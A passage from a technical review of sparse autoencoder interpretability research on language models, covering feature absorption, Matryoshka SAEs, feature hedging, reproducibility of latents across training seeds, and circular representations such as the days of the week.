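Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as a property with known answers. They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. For each letter, they also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, on the model's activations at the word. The probe for S gives a direction for "starts with S" without relying on an SAE.

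They then looked for the latents that best matched the probes in Google DeepMind's published SAEs for this model, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Many SAEs had one or two obvious candidates for a letter, but none classified first letters as well as the probes did.

One SAE on layer 3 shows why. It has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell the word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" is active instead. This second latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the broad latent's. However, it is about five times as active on "short" as the broad latent is on other words, so it contributes about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

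The researchers checked whether the model uses this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for S, relative to the other letters, far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the model represents "short" as starting with S, and the exception exists only in the SAE's broad latent. "Starts with S, except for 'short'" describes how this dictionary splits information among its latents, and there is no reason to think the model itself has such a category.

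Not every split has this problem. Another SAE has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the letter well, and an analyst can easily find both. Absorption is worse because the exceptions look arbitrary and don't show up among the examples that activate the broad latent most. A latent that seems to detect deception could fail to activate on some kinds of deception, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on it to catch deception.

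Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking at words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main latents were active. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and its direction overlapped with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

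"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including L1 SAEs for two other small models and TopK SAEs for one of them. The measured rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. It is probably an underestimate, because the metric leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. The metric also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information from the word to the position where it produces the answer.

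All these measurements concern spelling, where the implication is exact and there are thousands of narrow cases to absorb, so rates for other kinds of concept could be quite different. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve spelling, from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that responded to "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own.

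### Taking "Einstein" apart

If latents in large dictionaries absorb or combine broader features, we should be able to find those features in the latents' decoder directions. Leask and colleagues looked for them with a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of on a model's activations. They used the GPT-2 small SAE with 49,152 latents, which has one decoder direction per latent. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

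One of the 49,152 latents responds to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE broke it down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. We would expect the last from absorption, since "Einstein" starts with E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

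To check whether such breakdowns make sense in general, the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, describe the latents and meta-latents. They then gave it the descriptions of the meta-latents active on a given latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It picked correctly for 73% of the 1,000 latents sampled, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained on the model's activations. Replacing the meta-SAE's decoder directions with the nearest ones from such an SAE, and retraining the meta-SAE's encoder, reduced its accuracy only slightly. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in large SAEs are often compositions of latents from smaller SAEs, and so are not atomic.

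The experiment shows that the directions in the large dictionary share a lot of structure, since random directions in 768 dimensions would be much harder to reconstruct from four entries each. But this isn't enough to show that the latents aren't atomic.

First, the meta-SAE leaves nearly half the variance unexplained. Colour and shape fully specify a blue square, but the meta-latents on the list do not single out Einstein, since Manfred Eigen was also a famous German scientist whose name starts with E. The difference between the two could be in the part of the direction that the meta-SAE fails to reconstruct. If so, the latent may contain a feature for Einstein in particular as well as several broad ones.

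Atomic features can also share structure. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the model stores features with similar effects in similar directions. Suppose that each feature in a cluster points along $(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{u}_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is a unit vector shared by the cluster and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is a perpendicular unit vector specific to that feature. A meta-SAE could explain about half the variance with one meta-latent for $\mathbf{c}$, even if the model always used each feature as a single unit. To distinguish atomic features from features made of separate parts, we would need to know whether the model ever uses the parts separately. One test is to remove the "German" part of the Einstein latent and see whether only the relevant predictions change.

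The matching test is also fairly easy. The four wrong answers came from random latents, so getting the topic roughly right would often be enough. GPT-4o-mini also based its description of each meta-latent on the latents that the meta-latent was active on, including the one GPT-4o-mini later had to identify.

Finally, the meta-SAE is also an SAE whose size and sparsity researchers chose. A larger meta-SAE might split "German" into narrower meta-latents or fuse it with "scientist", for the same reasons that an ordinary SAE might. Its meta-latents therefore aren't necessarily the atoms that the original SAE failed to find. Leask and colleagues say that their methods don't identify canonical units.

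I think the absorption experiments are better evidence that some narrow latents have parts, because the researchers identified one part and showed that the model uses it.

### Keeping the broad latents

Bussmann and colleagues argue that these problems come from the training objective and that a simple change can greatly reduce them. They use what they call a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls. It contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each consisting of the first $m$ latents of the full one, and every one of them has to reconstruct the input on its own:

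$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes. A small extra term discourages dead latents. In the main experiments, on Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In the "lion" example, suppose the smallest dictionary includes the "starts with L" latent but not the "lion" latent. Its squared error on "lion" is 1 if the broad latent is active, since it misses only $\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}}$, and 2 if the broad latent is inactive. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss. With an L1 penalty, it reduces the penalty by at most $0.59\lambda$ per dictionary that contains both latents, which is much less than 1 for any ordinary value of $\lambda$.

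The measured gains are large. Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same width, with an average of 40 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating concepts, so removing the latents for one concept did less damage to others. On most measures they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still responded to both.

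The improvement in composition is smaller. Meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE with 36,864 latents, and 42% in those of a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. If this percentage measures composition, much of the composition remains. Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers can check latents against the known state of the board, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs, and slightly worse when many latents were active.

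There is a more basic cost, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe. A dictionary that is too small to give correlated features their own latents tends to mix them, because representing several features imperfectly can give a lower error than representing one perfectly. They call this hedging. (A badly chosen L0 can also mix correlated features, according to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025).)

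In one demonstration of hedging, a single latent was trained on two features. The broad feature appeared in 25% of inputs, and the narrow one accompanied it a fifth of the time. The latent learned the broad direction plus about a quarter of the narrow one, because the mixture reduces error. A latent that points exactly along the broad direction misses the narrow feature in 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it toward the narrow direction by the right amount reduces the error to about 0.038. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in small dictionaries but persisted even with 65,536 latents.

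The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the narrow feature to the broad latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to balance the two by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model, a weight of 0.25 made them nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, a Matryoshka SAE that weighted each dictionary 0.75 times as much as the next larger one beat both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several measures. But a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature. *HiPACE* (2026) identifies a related gap in the theory. The argument that the first latent will match the broad feature needs an additional assumption about the data or the training.

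Matryoshka training may also leave a milder form of absorption. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs on vision models in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* In the Matryoshka SAEs, broad latents were less often silent when a narrower one was active, but they still tended to activate more weakly as the narrower one activated more strongly. Bussmann and colleagues' version, which nests dictionaries of different sizes, learned mostly abstract latents with no clear order from general to specific. *Tree SAE* (2026) also cites a toy dataset with known hierarchical features that Matryoshka SAEs can't fully reconstruct, although another design can.

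The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is strong evidence that most of the gaps in broad latents come from the training objective. Two analysts can therefore get different latents from the same activations because they chose different objectives. For first letters, the probe and the interventions give a good reason to prefer one result because they don't depend on the SAE, but most concepts have no such independent check. The analyst also has to choose how many dictionaries to nest and how large to make them. Bussmann and colleagues found that using three instead of five increased absorption, while using ten reduced it slightly but made the latents harder to interpret. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same latents.

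## Do separate training runs on the same activations find the same features?

Separate training runs on the same activations find only some of the same features. For runs that differ only in their random seed, published figures for the overlap range from under 2% of latents to over 90%. This spread comes partly from real differences between SAEs and partly from how researchers count a match.

### One-to-one matching

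The one-to-one pairing that Paulo and Belrose use makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Starting with the closest pair doesn't always achieve this. Suppose latents A and B from one run have these cosines with latents C and D from another:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for an average of 0.50. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 0.825. Two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each have too many possible pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one efficiently.

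A shared latent must pass the 0.7 test with the same partner in both the decoder and encoder pairings. The two pairings are a useful check on each other, since the average cosine was 0.72 where they agreed and 0.33 where they disagreed.

### Two runs, then nine

The main experiment used TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Two SAEs trained this way shared 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Meta's much larger Llama 3 8B.

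A latent that is missing from one other run might still turn up in a third, so Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. The share of a dictionary's latents with no counterpart fell from 58% with one run for comparison to about 35% with eight. The decline was slow, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero, but nine runs are too few to say where it levels off.

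The overlap fell as the dictionary size and the number of active latents, $k$, increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. These effects help explain why Leask and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs with fewer latents, found a match for 94% of them.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences between runs. Sparser SAEs and longer training both increase absorption, but they also increase the overlap between runs. Paulo and Belrose point instead to the loss function, which has many local minima (solutions that no small change improves). The minimum that training reaches depends on the starting weights. TopK may make this worse because its cut-off is abrupt, so a tiny change in the input can replace one active latent with another.

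Spare capacity is another likely cause of differences between runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs on artificial data with 80 known features. With 160 latents, the average cosine similarity was 0.95 between the known features and their matching latents, but only 0.77 between two runs. Several latents can be reasonable matches for one feature, and different runs end up with different ones. Too little capacity also reduces agreement. With 80 latents for 800 features, the average was 0.75 against the known features and 0.60 between runs.

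### Unmatched latents often make sense

To find out whether the unmatched latents were just noise that researchers could ignore, Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted whether the latent was active on new text. The average accuracy was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a single run probably misses many interpretable features.

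A control experiment weakens this conclusion. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. The SAEs' latents could still get high scores for their descriptions, but few of them recurred from run to run. A high score therefore shows that a latent responds to a recognisable pattern in the text, but not that the model learned to represent that pattern. The Supreme Court latent may correspond to a real feature of Pythia, but its score isn't enough to show that it does.

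### Which latents recur?

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. Each had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token, and again only the initial weights differed. With so many runs, the researchers could estimate how often each individual latent reappears. For a latent with decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the estimate is the share of the other 95 runs that contain a similar direction:

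$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j^{(r)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if run $r$ has a match and 0 otherwise. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents was about 0.75, but individual latents varied widely. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and slightly under a tenth were unstable.

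Stable latents contribute much more to the reconstruction than unstable ones. When the researchers deleted randomly chosen stable latents, the reconstruction got much worse, and so did GPT-2's next-token predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Deleting four times as many unstable latents did much less damage. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, but deleting four times as many still removed more activations in total.

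Stable and unstable latents also had different descriptions. Typical unstable latents responded to the letters "Tro" or "wr" at the start of a word, while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. So a latent that fails to recur is more likely to represent a narrow spelling pattern than an important concept. There are exceptions, possibly including the Supreme Court latent.

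As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. It also varied by model and layer. With 16,384 latents, it was 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 latents raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M but cut it to 9% at that GPT-2 layer, so larger dictionaries are not always less reproducible.

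### Different latents in the same subspace

Unstable latents could be random artifacts, or they could be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the activations contain a structure confined to a plane. One run might describe it with one set of directions in the plane and a second run with another set. None of the individual latents would then recur, even though both sets span the same plane.

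Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable latents in GPT-2 tend to be in the same regions of activation space in each run. The unstable latents of one run effectively occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable latents. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also account well for the unstable latents of other runs. This alone is not very strong evidence, because any 500-dimensional subspace would capture 65% of the squared length of a random direction on average. More convincingly, a classifier trained to pick out one run's unstable latents from their decoder directions worked almost as well on other runs.

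One experiment tested whether a shared subspace could cause instability, using artificial activations in 32 dimensions built from 100 known features. Eighty of the features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. TopK SAEs found the eighty unrelated features in nearly every run. Latents for the planar features reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the original features less well. However, the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

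Rotation within the plane can't fully explain that low figure. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows a match within about 46 degrees on either side of a latent, which covers about a quarter of the directions in the plane. If every run had spread many latents around the plane, nearly all of them would have matched. The SAEs probably put few latents in the plane or learned latents that mixed planar features with others.

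The individual features were still partly recoverable. The researchers took activations for which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted what the stable latents explained, and grouped the remainders into twenty clusters. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the planted features than the SAE's own latents were. This method only works if the researchers know how many features to look for, and nobody knows that for a language model.

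Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows only that a shared subspace can produce instability, not that it produces all the instability in real models. Curved representations, for example, could also have several equally good descriptions, and different runs could find different ones.

### Steadier dictionaries

Many latents recur across runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the ones that recur most often. They pooled the latents of several runs, skipping any whose cosine similarity with a latent already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then estimated how often each pooled latent recurs, kept the 16,384 that recur most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and far fewer of its latents were unstable. An SAE built from the latents that recur least often did worse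 than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

On standard benchmarks, the pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary one on two measures and slightly worse on two others, so the extra stability came with little loss in performance. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one, though a modest number is enough. The final training made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction, even if each contributes little.

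In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tried a method that takes less compute, penalising large weights during training. On Pythia 70M, this raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%, but it also left most of the dictionary dead. In one case, only about 1,700 of 16,384 latents stayed live, so the number of recurring latents rose proportionally much less, from at most 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary, but did not compare their SAEs with ordinary ones of that size.

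### Why 30%, 42% and 75% are not comparable

It would be easy to read the three main figures as showing that GPT-2 has more reproducible features than Pythia or Llama. But almost everything else about the experiments differs too:

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 30% | 42% | 75% |
| Activations | Feedforward layer | Feedforward layer | Residual stream |
| Latents | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
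| Must decoder directions match? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must encoder vectors match? | Yes | Yes | No |

The 75% figure for GPT-2 comes from 96 runs, but it is still an average overlap between two runs, like the other two figures, under a looser matching rule. This is because averaging $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents gives the same number as finding the share of latents with a match in each of the other 95 runs and averaging those shares. Using nearest neighbours instead of one-to-one pairs also makes little difference, since Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matches with the Hungarian algorithm.

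Requiring encoder vectors to match as well can greatly reduce the share of latents that count as matched. Jedryszek and Crook found that, with the weight penalty, about 50% of live latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only about 35% also met the encoder requirement. Without the penalty, the figures were just under 10% and under 2%.

The similarity cut-off matters just as much. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations with one trained on 500 million. Matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but only 2% also had both cosines above 0.7, so the two dictionaries could be described as two-thirds the same or almost entirely different, depending on whether the cut-off is applied. When the smaller training set was increased to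 50 million tokens, the figures rose to 83% and 29%, although that SAE's reconstructions were already close to those of the 500-million-token SAE.

All these percentages may also be higher than they would be for fully independent runs. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, gave every run the same data in the same order, which probably made the dictionaries more alike.

### Predicting stability from a single run

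Training many SAEs to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether they could predict this from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M from three seeds. They called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out latents with a match in only one.

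The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Using crowding to pick the stable latent from a random pair of one stable and one unstable latent is correct 82% of the time, compared with 61% when using how often each latent is active. Combining crowding with five other statistics, including frequency and average activation strength, raises this to 87%.

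Crowded latents were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised the researchers. They had expected every run to find an isolated direction, but to have more freedom in where it placed latents in a crowded region. However, a crowded latent has many similar directions around it, so it could pass the 0.7 test by matching the wrong one.

Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing activations. Stable latents and their matches were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was close to zero. The agreement was strongest for the most crowded latents. In another control, they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its crowding but removes any real correspondence with the first, and found that crowding no longer predicted anything. These checks make it unlikely that the result is an artefact of the matching rule.

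The reason crowding helps is less clear. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions contain important concepts that get many latents in every run, while isolated latents are often accidents of the starting weights. If so, the clusters of narrow latents that feature splitting produces may be more reproducible than they look.

A predictor fitted to Pythia 70M worked almost as well on Pythia 160M as one fitted to Pythia 160M itself. It also worked on GPT-2 small, though somewhat less accurately, after the researchers rescaled the statistics. However, all the models were small, and all the SAEs used TopK. With 256 active latents instead of 64, only 3% of latents were stable and the predictor was much less accurate. As in the other experiments, every run saw the data in the same order.

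### Should researchers require consistency?

Song and colleagues argue that separate training runs should find the same features. Describing latents takes a lot of work, and researchers have to repeat it for every new SAE if the latents don't recur. Methods that change a model's behaviour by editing a latent also depend on that latent being well defined. In the 2026 version of their paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, they ask researchers to report consistency routinely, along with reconstruction and sparsity.

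One proposed measure is the average cosine similarity between decoder directions matched by the Hungarian algorithm. It was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia 160M. This means that matched directions are fairly similar on average, not that 80% of latents recur. Similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent.

Song and colleagues use this result to argue that SAEs can achieve high consistency, contrary to the view that they can only offer a useful decomposition. They add that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that one run may be enough for exploration, but argue that it isn't enough for claims about causes or safety. That seems right, since a claim about a particular latent is hard to check if nobody else can find it.

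Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs to be more consistent than ReLU ones. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The disagreement may come partly from how consistency was measured, because the ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents, which pull down an average over the whole dictionary. Song and colleagues also tuned each design separately to make it as consistent as possible. Requiring researchers to report consistency would not make their results comparable until they agree on a measure.

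Features can also be consistent across runs without being correct. The sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the random seed, so two runs could learn a "starts with S" latent with the same gaps and still score well on consistency.

Latents from separate training runs can have similar decoder directions but different activations, so comparing directions is not enough to show that the runs found the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) measured both in TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M. Matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but of the 40 latents that each SAE used per token, only about 23 had a match that was active in the other SAE. Latents with similar directions can also affect the model differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have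 the same effect on the model's output when removed.

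## How do architecture, sparsity and the shape of the representation change what is found?

The analyst chooses an SAE's architecture and level of sparsity, and either choice can determine whether the SAE finds a concept at all. Whether it does depends largely on the concept's shape in activation space, which may be a single direction, a cluster or a curve such as a circle.

### Each encoder assumes a geometry

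Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that an SAE can isolate a concept only if the concept's shape suits the encoder. The encoder determines each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which the latent is active. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the vector's entries exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK SAE, a latent's value must also be among the $k$ largest, so its receptive field is made up of wedges that narrow to a point.

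ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. TopK SAEs assume that concepts lie at different angles. They also assume that every concept needs the same number of latents, because $k$ is the same for every input.

If a cluster of activations is surrounded by other clusters, no ReLU latent can respond to it alone, however long the SAE is trained. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, and any boundary that puts this cluster on the active side puts at least one other cluster there too. The SAE may still reconstruct the cluster well.

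Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial two-dimensional clusters, treating each cluster as a concept. For a cluster far from the origin, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1. For one near the origin, they never exceeded 0.5. TopK latents did fairly poorly on both. Another test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than its number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK fixes $k$ only on average, so it should have less trouble here, but they did not test it.

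The researchers also built an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in activation space, and is active when the input is closer to that prototype than to most others. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the best latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten image classes in the vision model DINOv2.

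These tests suit SpaDE, because all the concepts were mutually exclusive and a method based on nearby prototypes is good at finding clusters. Under superposition, an activation is a sum of many features, so two inputs that share a feature can be far apart. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts, and they don't claim SpaDE is the best design in general. Their criticism of the other designs is better supported, because the limits on ReLU latents follow from geometry alone.

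### When too few latents are active

Researchers usually treat L0 as a trade-off in which more active latents improve reconstruction and fewer are easier to interpret. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a lower L0 learns the wrong latents.

The paper's simplest toy model has five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so an average input contains two. One of them, the shared feature, tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the shared feature. When the shared feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those latents acquired a negative component of it.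 In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

This is a form of hedging caused by too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary. In a larger toy model, with 50 features and an average of 11 active per input, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Someone comparing the two by reconstruction and sparsity would reject the correct one. The paper also proves that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so a better starting point can't solve the problem.

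Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but it did less damage than setting it too low. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while with an L0 of 5 all of them were affected. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully repair the dictionary.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model, so the researchers looked for a measurable sign of mixing. Latents that contain some of the same features should point in more similar directions. In the toy models, the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 did best on a set of more than 100 text classification tasks that use only a few latents. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

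This is decent evidence that an L0 of 50 is too low for these two models, but not that 200 is exactly right. At one layer of Gemma, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. At another layer, an L0 of 750 seemed to be too high for some latents and too low for others, so a single correct value may not exist. A higher L0 may also make latents less reproducible, as the seed comparisons on Pythia suggest.

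### Latents around a circle

A correct L0 is easiest to define if each feature is a single direction. Suppose instead that a model represents a cyclical quantity, such as the time of year, as a point on a circle of radius 1. An SAE has $n$ latents spaced evenly around the circle and activates one at a time. If the nearest latent is at an angle $\theta$ from the input, the best it can do is activate with strength $\cos\theta$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$. The worst inputs are halfway between two latents, where $\theta = \pi/n$:

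| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60° | 0.25 | 0.087 |
| 12 | 30° | 0.067 | 0.023 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.017 | 0.006 |

Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error roughly fourfold but never to zero, so further splitting always reduces it, even though the circle has no natural boundaries for the narrower latents to follow. The division into 24 latents would come from the size of the dictionary, even though an analyst could describe them as 24 parts of the year.

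If the inputs are spread evenly, rotating all the latents by the same angle leaves every number in the table unchanged. Two training runs with different seeds could therefore learn equally good sets of 12 latents, with one set rotated by 15° relative to the other. The usual matching rule would count these latents as matches, because each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the nearest latent in the other set. But each latent would be active on only half of the inputs that activate its match. Two equally good sets can be further apart when the feature has more dimensions.

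### Are the days of the week a circle?

The best evidence that language models use circular representations comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes divides it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circular feature is irreducible because a point's horizontal position on the circle restricts its vertical position.

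To look for such features, they grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and examined what each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small, they found groups in which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century lie on circles in calendar order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also has circles for days and months.

They then tested whether models use these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day, which is strong evidence that Mistral uses the circle for this task. GPT-2 also has the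 circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

A circular arrangement of the days of the week could be a continuous ring or just seven points. Engels and colleagues saw signs of a ring, because "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this more directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

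Moving an early-layer activation around the ring of weekdays at a constant speed changed the model's output slowly near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equal push off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was uncertain between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring rather than along it.

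If the days are seven evenly spaced points, seven latents can reconstruct them perfectly, and splitting further does not reduce the error. Rotation also matters now, since turning all seven latents by half a step raises the squared error from 0 to 0.19. Different seeds should therefore find the same seven directions. This agrees with the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier, in which a weekday latent splits into latents for individual days.

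However, the days of the week are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also caution that low sensitivity to small changes may not reliably identify the activations a model actually produces.

### How SAEs divide up a curved feature

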